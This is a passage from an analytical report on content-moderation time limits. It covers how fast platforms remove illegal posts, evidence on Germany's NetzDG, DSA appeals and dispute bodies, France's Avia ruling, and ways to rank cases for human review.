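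The sample could make platforms look faster or slower than they are. It leaves out illegal posts that nobody removed, which makes platforms look faster. It also leaves out illegal posts that platforms removed under their own terms. If software quickly removes the obvious cases under those terms, and companies consider legality only after a complaint, the posts they label illegal would be ones that took unusually long to remove. Outsiders can't check the labels because the database doesn't include the posts.

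### What would faster removal achieve?

To estimate how removal delays affect the spread of illegal posts, Truong and colleagues simulated a network of 10,006 accounts that follow one another as real Twitter users did. At each step, an account may post something new or reshare something from its feed, favoring recent and popular messages. One new message in 100 is illegal. The simulation deletes each illegal message from every feed with probability 1 − e^(−1/τ) per step, which reproduces the survival curve. For each value of τ, the researchers compared 70 runs with 70 runs without removal.

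Removal cut the illegal share of users' feeds by at least 95% when the average delay was below about nine hours. With an average delay of one day, it cut views of illegal posts by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, it had almost no effect on the illegal share of feeds. The delays for Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube are all longer than 46 days.

Nine hours is an average, so with τ at that value, about 7% of illegal posts are still online after a full day. The simulation also assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as lawful ones and equally easy to detect, and that users don't change what they post when removals become faster. It leaves out recommended posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. If illegal posts are more appealing than lawful ones, late removal does more harm than the simulation suggests.

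### A clock that starts too late

Short deadlines may help less than these results suggest. Truong and colleagues point out that a deadline that starts with a notice doesn't shorten the time before anyone reports the post. Much of the delay must fall in that period, because platforms report a median response time of under 24 hours after a notice.

Suppose an illegal post is online for 30 days before someone reports it, and the platform then takes a day to remove it. Cutting the limit from 24 hours to one hour would reduce the post's total time online from 31 days to just over 30, and nearly everyone who was going to see it would have done so before it was reported.

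The median is an imperfect guide because it covers notices of all kinds, leaves out cases where the platform didn't act, and doesn't show how long the slowest cases take. HateAid's *1 Jahr DSA* (2025) describes 231 illegal items that the group found on large platforms between April 2024 and March 2025. The group says such material often stays up too long, or permanently, even after people report it.

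Schneider and Rizoiu's model makes it possible to calculate how much the starting point matters. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, treat harmful posts rather like infections. Each post directly prompts an average of n further harmful posts, which prompt others in turn. If the platform removes every harmful post a time Δ after it appears, each one prompts only n_Δ others, and the share of harmful posts prevented is

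(n − n_Δ) / (1 − n_Δ)

They fitted the model to tweets from 2022. For the hashtag #climatescam, n is about 0.75, so one post leads to a chain of 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 posts, including itself. Half of the direct responses come within seven and a half minutes, but about 14% come after the first day. Removal after 24 hours therefore lowers n to about 0.65 and shortens the chain to about 2.8 posts, a reduction of 29%. For #americafirst, where posts prompt fewer responses, the reduction is 13%.

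Schneider and Rizoiu describe 24 hours as the EU's current limit, although the DSA doesn't set one. More importantly, they count the time from when a post appears. The table applies their formula for #climatescam to a deadline counted from when the platform receives a notice, assuming that the platform uses the full time allowed.

| | 24-hour limit | One-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports each post immediately | 29% prevented | 47% prevented |
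| Someone reports each post after a day | 26% prevented | 29% prevented |

The shorter limit prevents far more harm when reports come immediately, but only about three percentage points more when they come a day late. In both cases, reviewers lose 23 hours in which to check the post.

The two models differ on how much a one-day delay matters, partly because Schneider and Rizoiu count new harmful posts, while the 60% figure from Truong and colleagues refers to views. In the simulation, removal after several days still helps, so its posts must circulate for much longer than typical tweets. Neither model was tested directly on unlawful posts. The hashtags mark political opinions, many of them lawful, and the simulation has no real content.

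A deadline could still shorten the time harmful material stays up before a notice if it led companies to screen all uploads. But because few uploads are harmful, screening them all would cause many more wrongful removals.

### How much of the audience has already gone?

Facebook posts reach their audience quickly. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) tracked public posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian and predicted how much engagement, such as likes, comments and shares, the removed posts would have received if they had stayed up. Removal prevented only 24% to 30% of that engagement.

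Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025) reports that the sample covered 2.6 million posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages in summer 2023. Posts took a median of three hours to get half of their engagement, and 83.5% of engagement came within 48 hours. Most of the removed posts were spam, so the figures may not hold for threats or terrorist videos.

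Removal can also come too late to prevent much engagement. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) found that Facebook began removing older posts nearly a week after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and that those removals prevented less than 1% of the posts' predicted future engagement.

The most popular 1% of the English posts received 58% of all engagement, according to Northeastern University. A platform might therefore prevent more exposure by reviewing fast-spreading posts first than by answering every notice a few hours sooner. A uniform deadline could discourage this because it would make every post equally urgent, regardless of how many views it had.

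Audience size is a poor measure of some harms, though. An intimate image may have only eight viewers, but one of them could be the victim's employer. Removing it after 46 days would hardly change total views, but could still matter a great deal to the victim.

### The same images, reported in two ways

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how X handled non-consensual intimate images before the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law. They generated nude pictures of five women who don't exist, checked that the faces didn't match real people, and posted each picture ten times from new accounts. They reported 25 of the posts as copyright violations and the other 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity.

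| | Copyright report | Non-consensual nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed within 21 days | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time to removal | about 13 to 25 hours, 20 on average | none removed |
| Accounts that X temporarily suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

X handled the copyright reports in batches, removing all the copies of each woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals may reflect only five separate decisions. Even so, a result of five out of five in one group and none out of five in the other would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

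Copyright law (the DMCA) puts a platform at legal risk if it ignores a valid notice, while X's nudity policy was only a promise. Li, the lead author, told Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn’t." Legal pressure is the most likely explanation, but the reports also differed in other ways. The copyright form asked for a street address, a link to the original picture and a formal legal statement, and X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a shorter message. X also allows consensual nudity, so a reviewer had to decide whether to believe a nudity report.

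The DMCA sets no deadline in hours, yet X acted on every copyright report in about a day. Liability alone apparently made the company act quickly, which supports the earlier argument that penalties and deadlines have separate effects.

In the researchers' test, X also removed 25 images at the request of fictitious copyright owners with randomly generated addresses. Someone trying to suppress a lawful picture could have done the same thing. The copyright channel worked so well for victims partly because X didn't closely check who was complaining. Li told Hindi that a law requiring fast removal risks collateral damage and still leaves victims to search for the images and report them again on each new website.

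The audit covered one platform, X, and its images showed only young white women. Repeating it now would show whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act has changed how X treats nudity reports. Researchers could also measure wrongful removals by sending deliberately weak requests, as Dara did in India.

### Did Germany's law reduce hate?

*Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) compared 602 German followers of the far-right party AfD with 735 followers of a similar Austrian party who lived outside Germany, mostly in Austria. Software rated about 160,000 of their tweets on migration and religion for several kinds of hate, from 0 to 100. After the NetzDG took effect, German scores fell by about two points relative to the comparison group. The score for attacks on someone's identity fell by 2.6 points, from an average of 57. The number of tweets that clearly contained such attacks fell by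 11%, or about one tweet per user every three months. Threats didn't change measurably.

Scores followed similar trends in both groups before the law, which makes the comparison more credible. But in the raw averages, the German score for identity attacks fell by only 2.5 points, while the comparison group's rose by 5.8, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that the German score would also have risen without the law.

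Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, compared groups of users within Germany's online debate, using tweets that contained the German word for refugee. Relative to other users, toxicity fell by 19% among those who had been in the most toxic quarter before the law, and by about 5% among AfD followers.

The 19% figure is probably too high. Some users were probably in the top quarter because of a few unusually angry tweets, and they would have looked calmer later even without any law. Selecting AfD followers avoids this problem, so the 5% figure is more convincing.

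Both studies could collect only tweets that were still online, so a lower score may mean either that Twitter deleted hateful tweets or that people wrote fewer of them. Andres and Slivko favour the second explanation, citing an experiment by Jiménez Durán in which Twitter deleted only slightly more of the hateful tweets that were reported (3.5%) than of those that were not (2.1%). If users mainly censored themselves, the speed of removal may have mattered little.

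Toxicity scores also don't measure whether a post is illegal. In the study by Jiménez Durán and colleagues, "I don't like refugees" scores 0.41 out of 1, slightly above the average for tweets about refugees. Toxicity may therefore fall partly because people no longer feel free to express some lawful opinions, or because they express them more politely.

Some hate may also have moved to other platforms. ISD, a research group that studies extremism, investigated how the German far right used other platforms to avoid regulation under the NetzDG (ISD, 2024). Twitter data can't show how much hate moved, but if much of it did, we wouldn't expect violence to fall.

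Jiménez Durán and colleagues tested whether the law reduced violence, using records of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents, most of them property damage, in 4,466 German municipalities from 2016 to 2019. They checked whether incidents fell more where the AfD had more Facebook followers per person, since people there had presumably seen more anti-refugee posts. After the law, a municipality one standard deviation above average on this measure had about 1% fewer incidents than would otherwise be expected. The 1% is approximate because most municipalities had no incidents in most quarters.

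This method compares places, so it doesn't give a national total. The national estimate, about 250 fewer hate crimes a year, comes from comparing Germany with a weighted average of other countries, chosen from a pool of 21 to match Germany's earlier trend. Countries record hate crimes differently, so this estimate is less reliable than the local comparison.

Refugee arrivals had slowed sharply by spring 2016, well before the law, which makes the end of the refugee crisis a less likely explanation for the fall in violence. The estimates also barely changed when the researchers controlled for AfD votes, Facebook use and the number of refugees. It is hard to think of another event that would have reduced violence specifically where the AfD had many Facebook followers, though the study can't rule one out.

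It is less clear how the law might have reduced violence. Surveys showed no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees. The estimated fall was twice as large for attacks by groups as for attacks by individuals, which could mean the law made it harder to organise attacks online. However, the researchers could identify the number of attackers in only 9% of incidents. Group attacks also seem to have been more common than individual attacks in those incidents, so the percentage fall may not have been larger for groups.

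Even if the NetzDG reduced violence, the studies don't show that its 24-hour limit was responsible, because the law also introduced complaint forms, public reports and large fines. Jiménez Durán and colleagues count its effects from October 2017, three months before it fully applied, so any drop in violence during those months must have come from companies or users anticipating the rules.

### What does fast software leave up?

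An average delay can combine very fast and very slow removals. If software removed 60% of a platform's illegal posts within minutes and the other 40% stayed up for 75 days, the average delay would be 30 days. Making the software twice as fast would barely change that average. Such a mixture would also explain why some posts last much longer than the survival curve predicts. Facebook reports a recall of 52% for its automated removals in the EU, so the slow group could be large, although reviewers may quickly catch some of what the software doesn't remove.

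Some of the harmful material that is slow to come down is probably new, because hash matching can't recognise new material and generative AI makes it easy to produce. Li and colleagues waited at least ten days before reporting their images, to give X a chance to find them, but the images stayed up.

Altered copies can also stay up. Li and colleagues note that people can edit an image to get past even the looser kinds of hash matching. In their early tests, when they reported only one copy of an image, X left identical copies up, even those posted by the same account. Matching software catches copies only if the company runs it on that material.

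Software also tends to miss new code words and memes, because it has been trained on few past decisions about them. The hardest cases depend on facts that the post doesn't contain, such as whether the person in an intimate picture agreed to its publication, or whether the uploader of a film clip has a licence. Truong and colleagues found that TikTok took an average of one day to remove content that endangered children but 54 days for fraud, perhaps because a fraudulent advertisement can look ordinary until someone loses money. A message such as "See you outside school tomorrow" may be a threat that only its recipient understands. Software can't detect such a threat until the recipient reports it, and a reviewer may then need to ask what happened before.

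## Do appeals correct the errors?

Appeals, which supporters of fast removal can cite as a safeguard, correct a wrongful removal only if the uploader notices it, complains and gets a careful second decision while the post still matters. Most of the evidence comes from the EU, where the DSA lets users contest platforms' decisions and makes platforms count the results.

### Who can contest a decision?

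An EU user can complain to the platform, take the dispute to an outside body or go to court. If a complaint shows that removed material broke neither the law nor the platform's terms, the platform must reverse its decision "without undue delay", according to the text Prighter reproduces. National regulators certify the outside bodies as independent, and *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* counts nine of them in eight member states. The bodies charge users little or nothing, but platforms only have to engage with them in good faith and can reject their decisions. A court's ruling is binding, but going to court usually takes far longer and costs far more.

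People whose reports a platform rejected have the same rights, as the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains. Other takedown laws treat the two sides less equally.

| Law | If the platform removes the material | If the platform refuses to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | The uploader can complain, use a dispute body or sue | The person who reported it can do the same |
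| EU terrorist content regulation | The platform or uploader can challenge the order | The authority can seek a fine |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | The Act gives the uploader no appeal procedure | The requester can complain to the FTC |
| US copyright law (DMCA) | The uploader can send a counter-notice | The copyright owner can sue the platform |
| India's three-hour rule | The rules don't require anyone to tell the uploader about the order | The platform risks liability for the material |

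Even the American counter-notice process is slow. The host normally waits at least ten business days before restoring material, which can stay down longer if the copyright owner sues. Outside the DSA, a platform therefore faces more risk from the person who wants a post removed than from its author, and this imbalance lowers the threshold for removal.

### Fifty million reversals

In the DSA's first two years, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These totals include decisions to suspend accounts and to make posts less visible. Appeals correct many decisions, but the 30% figure doesn't measure errors in decisions that nobody contested.

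Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lets readers compare complaints with decisions in the EU for the first half of 2025. Some complaints and reversals relate to earlier decisions, so the percentages are approximate.

| | Decisions | Complaints | Reversals | Reversals per 100 complaints | Reversals per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 23.8 million | 2.25 million | 786,000 | 35 | 3.3 |
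| Accounts closed | 108.7 million | 3.80 million | 862,000 | 23 | 0.8 |
| Marketplace listings removed | 10.1 million | 141,000 | 12,000 | 8 | 0.1 |
| Reported posts left up | not given | 1.94 million | 190,000 | 10 | unknown |

A low appeal rate can mean that Facebook's decisions were good. Most owners of fake accounts, for example, presumably don't appeal when Facebook closes them. But a low rate can also mean that users never noticed the removal or didn't think an appeal was worth the effort. Users also don't appeal most often where Facebook makes the most mistakes. They appealed 21% of removals for hateful conduct and won 12% of those appeals, while for adult nudity they appealed 14% and won 55%.

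### What a successful appeal proves

Appeal statistics can't establish the overall error rate because they don't show how many unappealed removals were wrong. Suppose users appeal 3% of removals and half of the appeals succeed, roughly as happened at YouTube in spring 2020. The overall error rate is then at least 1.5%. It is exactly 1.5% if all the unappealed removals were correct, about 11% if 10% of them were wrong, and 50% if half of them were wrong.

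If users appeal a share a of removals and a share s of those appeals succeed, the error rate is at least a × s. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this minimum holds even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative. If they are, the true rate may be far above it.

The minimum depends on what counts as a reversal. If a platform restores a post because the uploader supplied new information, or out of goodwill, the original removal may have been correct. If one in five reversals is like this, the minimum falls from 1.5% to 1.2%. The minimum also assumes that the reversed removals are among those being counted, which Facebook's figures don't guarantee.

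Even a minimum count of mistakes can show that a company missed its accuracy target. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a company promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be mistakes, then makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 on appeal. The target allows 30,000 mistakes, so the company has missed it unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves wrong. Reversing only 20,000 would not show that it had met the target, because users may not have appealed its other mistakes, or may have appealed and lost.

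To estimate the error rate among all removals, the company would have to check some that nobody appealed. It could draw 1,000 of them at random and have specialists judge each one without seeing the original decision. If they found 80 mistakes, the error rate among unappealed removals would be 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 10%. Unappealed removals make up 97% of the total and successful appeals 1.5%, so the overall error rate would be 0.97 × 8% + 1.5%, or about 9.3%. The check would take 100 hours at six minutes per post.

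Appeals seem to leave many errors uncorrected. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta estimated that about 10% of its removals worldwide were mistakes. Earlier that year, successful complaints in the EU amounted to 3.3% of Facebook's removals there. If both figures applied to the same posts, complaints would have corrected about a third of the mistakes.

The same sampling works less well for harmful posts that stay up. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one violation. Rechecking a sample of reports the platform rejected would be more efficient, but it would miss harmful posts that nobody reported.

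### Where software made the first decision

On Facebook, complaints succeeded more often in categories where software had made most of the removals. The table shows seven of the 14 categories that Meta lists.

| Reason for removal | Removed automatically | Removals contested | Complaints that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 4% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14% | 55% |
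| Adult sexual solicitation | 78% | 16% | 58% |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 71% | 17% | 41% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18% | 16% |

A likely explanation is that a complaint about an automated removal leads to the post's first human review, while a complaint about a bullying removal usually leads to a second. But the categories also differ in other ways. A reviewer can often see at once that a picture contains no nudity, but may be reluctant to overrule a colleague's judgement about an insult. Fraud is one exception to the pattern, since software made only 54% of the removals, yet 54% of complaints about fraud removals succeeded.

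Meta also reported, by language, how often it later restored posts that software had removed on Facebook. The rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English and 23.1% in Italian. Meta's headline figure for Facebook and Instagram combined was 4.1%, lower than the rate for any language on Facebook, perhaps because it also covers accounts. Meta presented these rates as indicators of accuracy but acknowledged that not every restored post was a mistake and not every mistake led to a restoration. The rate may be higher in Italian than in Slovenian simply because Italian speakers complain more. Still, unless many of the restorations were undeserved, a large share of automated removals in some languages were wrong.

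### Does a person review the complaint?

The DSA requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, and forbids platforms from making them "solely on the basis of automated means". This wording leaves unclear how much a supervisor has to do. A person who reads every complaint would satisfy it, but a company might argue that a person who approves software's recommendations in batches does too.

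The largest companies could afford to have people review complaints. Facebook received about eight million in six months about removed posts, closed accounts and posts left up. At six minutes each, reviewing them would take around 800 full-time staff. Meta's median time for deciding a complaint on Facebook and Instagram was 0.9 hours, but that includes waiting time, so it doesn't show how long a reviewer spent on each post.

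A second reviewer with the same training may also repeat the first one's mistake. Few appeals will then succeed, and the system will look more accurate than it is.

Outside auditors have found problems with complaint handling. KPMG compared audits of platforms' compliance with the DSA and found that content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions in 2024/25, with internal complaints among the worst areas. In February 2026 the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, pointed to ongoing actions against Meta and X when asked about users' rights to report and appeal, according to MLex's *Very large platforms' user reporting actively monitored, EU commission says* (2026).

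### What the outside bodies see

The largest published set of independent decisions comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026). The Dublin-based body received more than 24,000 disputes about six platforms in that year. About 12,400 fell within its remit, and it made 10,285 decisions. These numbers are tiny compared with the 165 million internal complaints in two years.

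| Type of decision | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the material | 2,907 | Overturned the platform in 59% of cases |
| Received no material from the platform | 7,378 | Found for the user by default |

Appeals Centre Europe overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed, 63% of the refusals to remove and 35% of the account suspensions. These figures are not error rates for the platform, because many of the cases are harder than average, the platform having already rejected a complaint, and the people who pursue them are unusually persistent or well informed. Three campaign groups brought nearly half of the reviewed disputes about material left up and won 68% of them. Without those groups, the overturn rate for material left up would have been about 58% instead of 63%. The rate also varied by subject, as Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 70% of decisions to leave up reported hate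 speech but only 31% of decisions to leave up reported misinformation.

Some disputes are easy, though. At User Rights, a Berlin body where Eder and Russo work, platforms reversed their own decision in 35.8% of completed cases before the body had to rule, so many of these users apparently just needed someone to look again.

The default decisions don't show whether the platform was right. If Appeals Centre Europe counted them as reversals, its overturn rate would rise from 59% to 88%. User Rights found 84.4% of platform decisions unjustified, but that isn't comparable with the 59%. In User Rights' cases about restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the material, 66% of decisions were based on missing information.

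Platforms gave different reasons for sending nothing. YouTube told Courthouse News that it couldn't share users' data without an agreement protecting their privacy, and has since signed one. Appeals Centre Europe reports that platforms sometimes say they can't find the disputed content. Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.

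These decisions also provide little evidence about legal deadlines, because Appeals Centre Europe applies the platforms' own rules and doesn't accept disputes about illegal content or copyright. If a platform removed a post within an hour because of a terrorism order, the user would have to appeal elsewhere.

Platforms often leave their decisions in place even after a user wins an appeal. Eder and colleagues report that the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok, but only about 13% at Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful of cases in which platforms had followed its decisions on the campaign groups' disputes. *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026), by the centre's chief executive, argues that the decisions still help by exposing recurring failures. That may be true for hate speech in Slovak, where one group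 won 84% of its reviewed disputes, but it does little for a user whose account remains closed.

### What is a late correction worth?

Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide, whereas Facebook posts typically get half of their engagement within hours. A news post that is removed an hour after publication and restored two months later has lost almost its whole audience, even though it appears in the statistics as a corrected mistake. Internal complaints are much faster, but the 0.9 hours is counted from when the user complains, so if the user discovers the removal the next morning, the post has already been down overnight.

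A late reversal is worth more when the material keeps its value. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained to Appeals Centre Europe about an artistic nude that Facebook had removed, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. Meta restored the picture in March 2026, and people can still enjoy it. A suspended account may hold years of photographs or provide its owner's income, so getting it back after two months is much better than losing it permanently. A reversal can also cancel a strike that would later count against the user.

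Removing a harmful post late can't undo the views it has already had, and in the simulation by Truong and colleagues, removal stopped making much difference well before 65 days. In March 2026 the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist Instagram posts during or after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Many of the posts compared Black players to monkeys. Appeals Centre Europe overturned Meta's decision in all 20 cases it had reviewed by the time of its report, but several of the posts were still online.

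## Which rules keep removal fast without giving up human judgement?

Appeals often come too late to undo a mistake, so the first decision matters most. Lawmakers can improve it through the deadlines and penalties they set, and companies can improve it by assigning their scarce reviewers to the cases where human judgement helps most.

### Why France's Constitutional Council rejected two deadlines

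The French parliament passed the Avia law in May 2020, but the Constitutional Council struck down its main provisions on 18 June, before they took effect. Breyer published an English translation of the ruling in *Französisches Gesetz über illegale Online-Inhalte für verfassungswidrig erklärt*.

Hosts and publishers would have had one hour to remove terrorist or child sexual abuse material after an administrative authority asked them to. The penalty would have been a year in prison and a fine of €250,000, or €1.25 million for a company, according to Bird & Bird's *France passes a new legal framework for hosting providers*. Large platforms would also have had 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful hate speech and some sexual material. The 24 hours would have started when someone sent a report with their identity, the location of the material and a legal reason for removing it.

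The Council accepted that the state may suppress terrorist and child abuse material, but objected to the one-hour procedure. The authority alone decided what was unlawful, even when the illegality wasn't obvious. An appeal didn't suspend the order, and no court could rule within an hour, so a host that waited for a judge risked prison.

The Council rejected the 24-hour duty for different reasons. Platforms had to examine every report without help from a court and check each post against a long list of offences, including ones the report didn't mention. Some of those offences depend on legal technicalities or context. The Council considered 24 hours "extremely short" for this work, since many reports might be unfounded. The law didn't clearly excuse a platform that had made a reasonable effort, had no exemption for a flood of simultaneous reports, and imposed penalties from the first failure.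 The Council concluded that such provisions could "only encourage" platforms to remove whatever people reported, unlawful or not.

The Council based this prediction on incentives, because the deadlines never took effect. President Macron signed the law without them on 24 June (Library of Congress, 2020). Large platforms in Germany rejected most complaints under a 24-hour limit, which seems to contradict the Council, but Germany allowed seven days for harder cases and fined companies for systematic failure. (Truong and colleagues attribute a seven-day limit to the French law too, but the ruling mentions none.) The comparison suggests that the Council was right to worry about the penalty for a single mistake, and that a 24-hour limit can work without that penalty.

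Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, argued that the EU's planned one-hour rule for terrorist content might violate fundamental rights in the same way. The final regulation has more safeguards than the French law, but a legal challenge still doesn't postpone removal, which was one of the Council's main objections to that law.

### Fixed hours or "timely" action?

The EU chose flexible wording for the DSA. It requires "timely" decisions on notices and protects a host from liability only if the host acts "expeditiously" once it knows about illegal material. Truong and colleagues describe this as a shift away from enforceable time limits. Heldt (2020) suggested in *Loi Avia* that the French ruling could affect the DSA, though the DSA's wording doesn't prove that it did.

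A flexible standard lets a platform act within minutes on a death threat, take days over a satirical song, and take longer when reports surge. But a regulator can check a fixed limit by comparing two timestamps, whereas with "timely" the regulator and the platform can argue about what was reasonable, perhaps years later. A woman who reports an intimate image under the American law knows she can complain to the FTC if it is still up after 48 hours, while under the DSA she can't be sure when the platform is late.

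Fixed deadlines can protect careful review. A company that spends 20 hours reviewing a post under a 24-hour limit has complied, but under a vague standard it might remove the post early to be safe. American copyright law requires only "expeditious" removal, and hosts still take down lawful material in response to false notices. Replacing a fixed deadline with a vague one therefore doesn't by itself prevent over-removal.

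### Alternatives to one short limit

| Rule | Error it mainly reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Longer limits for unclear cases | Wrongful removals | Harmful posts that look ambiguous stay up longer |
| Reduced visibility during review | Missed violations, by limiting their audience | Lawful posts lose part of their audience |
| Pausing the clock for hard cases | Wrongful removals | Companies may pause too often |
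| Priority for trusted reporters | Missed violations in their reports | Other people's reports wait longer |
| Penalties for systematic failure only | Wrongful removals | One victim's ignored report may have no consequences |
| Penalties for wrongful removal | Wrongful removals | More violations stay up |

Germany's two limits gave reviewers more time for doubtful posts, but someone still had to separate the obvious from the doubtful within the first day. Software could help with this sorting. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which language models handle easy cases quickly and supply reasons that help people decide hard ones. But software may classify a case as easy only because it missed the context, so a confident score shouldn't count as proof that a post is manifestly unlawful.

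While a post waits for review, a platform could stop recommending it. Suppose the post has a 30% chance of being unlawful and would get 10,000 views before a reviewer reached it. Leaving it fully visible means 3,000 expected views of unlawful material. Removing it blocks 7,000 expected views of lawful material. A measure that blocks 80% of views allows 600 expected unlawful views and blocks 5,600 lawful ones, so its effects fall 80% of the way from full visibility to removal.

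If every view matters equally, reducing a post's visibility can never work better than both removing it and leaving it fully visible. Reduced visibility helps if the views it blocks do more harm than the views it allows, for example because recommendations would have shown a threat to thousands of strangers. It also keeps the post available to anyone with the link. It works poorly for intimate images, since a single view by the wrong person can do most of the damage. It wouldn't satisfy a law that requires removal unless legislators specified that it counts.

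Some evidence supports having milder measures available. In simulations from *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026), moderation systems that kept adjusting a mix of measures had the lowest overall losses in two scenarios and helped the platform recover better from a sudden shock. These results don't show how well any one measure works under a legal deadline.

A law could answer two of the Council's objections by pausing the deadline while a court considers a challenge and when far more reports arrive than usual. Harmful posts among the paused cases would stay up longer, and to save money, a company could claim that every case is hard. Legislators could limit this by capping pauses at, say, 5% of notices and requiring a written reason for each pause.

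Giving trusted reporters priority delays other people very little on a quiet day. If a fifth of the notices to the invented platform had priority, their average wait would fall from about four minutes to half a minute, while everyone else would wait about a minute longer. Other people would lose much more in the three-hour surge, when the team could reach 440 of 1,500 notices, or 29%, under a one-hour limit. If 300 came from trusted reporters, the team would have time for only 140 of the other 1,200, or 12%. Priority should mean faster review rather than automatic acceptance, because trusted reporters can be wrong.

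If a law penalizes systematic failure rather than each late decision, the company has less reason to remove a post it hasn't examined. Suppose a law required platforms to decide 95% of each month's notices within an hour. The invented platform receives about 72,000 notices a month, so the 1,060 that its reviewers couldn't reach during the surge are only about 1.5%. It could review all of them late, as time allowed, and still comply. But the late cases could always be the ones in Amharic, so a regulator would have to check each language separately.

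Penalties for wrongful removal matter most where authors have no remedy, because the company would otherwise have no reason to pay for review. But a company with too few reviewers would respond to these penalties by leaving more doubtful posts up. If it also faces heavy penalties for failing to remove posts and has an hour to decide, it may prefer to leave the country.

No country has tested these rules against each other. For private notices, I expect the best results from combining a fixed time limit that covers most notices rather than all, a capped right to pause the clock while the content's visibility is reduced, and penalties for high rates of either wrongful or missed removals.

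 None of these rules adds a single reviewer, however, so companies still have to choose which cases a person sees.

### Where should the next minute of review go?

A company can rank waiting items by the expected benefit per minute of review. Software scores each item and identifies which decision would stand if nobody reviewed it. It then estimates the chance that this decision is wrong and, from predicted views and severity, the harm that would build up while the item waited. It also estimates the chance that a reviewer would correct the mistake and how many minutes the review would take. Reviewers get the highest-ranked items, and the software updates the ranking as posts gain or lose viewers.

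Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, give a formula of this kind for checking answers written by AI:

review value = r × c × h / q

For moderation, r can stand for the chance that the unreviewed decision is wrong, c for the chance that a reviewer would correct it, h for the harm the correction would prevent, and q for the minutes the review would take. The numbers below are invented.

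| | Likely attack video | Possible threat | Long investment video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it breaks a rule | 98% | 40% | 45% |
| Decision without review | Remove | Leave up | Leave up |
| Chance that this is wrong (r) | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Chance that a reviewer corrects it (c) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Harm prevented (h) | 100 | 30 | 60 |
| Minutes (q) | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Value per minute | 0.6 | 4.8 | 0.9 |

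Reviewers should check the possible threat first. The attack video is by far the most dangerous item, and would do perhaps 1,000 units of harm if it stayed up, but the software will remove it anyway. A reviewer would help only if the video were lawful, for instance because it belongs to a news report, and that is unlikely.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly restored 1% of real attack videos, reviewing this one would cause 0.98 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.8 units of expected harm and prevent only 1.8. The ranking depends on the fallback rule too. If the software left unreviewed videos up, r would be 0.98 and h would be 1,000, and the attack video would move to the top of the ranking with a value of 294 per minute.

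### What happens when companies rank cases this way

Park and colleagues tested their formula on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, after deliberately making half of the answers wrong. When only 144 answers could be reviewed, ranking by risk and ranking by review value both selected almost only wrong answers. But the available evidence was enough to fix about 102 of the answers chosen by review value, and only about 43 of those chosen by risk.

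The test involved no human reviewers, and the review-value ranking relied on the researchers' own estimates of how fixable each type of error was. The ranking also left more severe errors unreviewed, because they were often hard to fix. In one run it skipped all 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding. A platform that ranked posts this way might keep neglecting complicated cases, such as coded threats.

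The formula is only as good as its estimate of r. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong, using signals such as the probabilities behind the language model's answer and its reported confidence. In one test on English texts, GPT-4o mini made 150 wrong decisions. The published figures imply that the new method caught about 100 of them with 148 reviews, while the best simple measure of uncertainty caught about 103 with 331. Results were mixed on videos in 12 languages, and the method produced no savings for several language models.

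Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Zefr, report that costs in the text test fell by 71%. That figure is too high because their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. Counting it once gives a cost of about $123, compared with $127 for no review. The gain is small because they priced a review at 64% of the cost of a mistake. For threats or terrorist material, a mistake would cost far more than a review, so better routing would be worth more.

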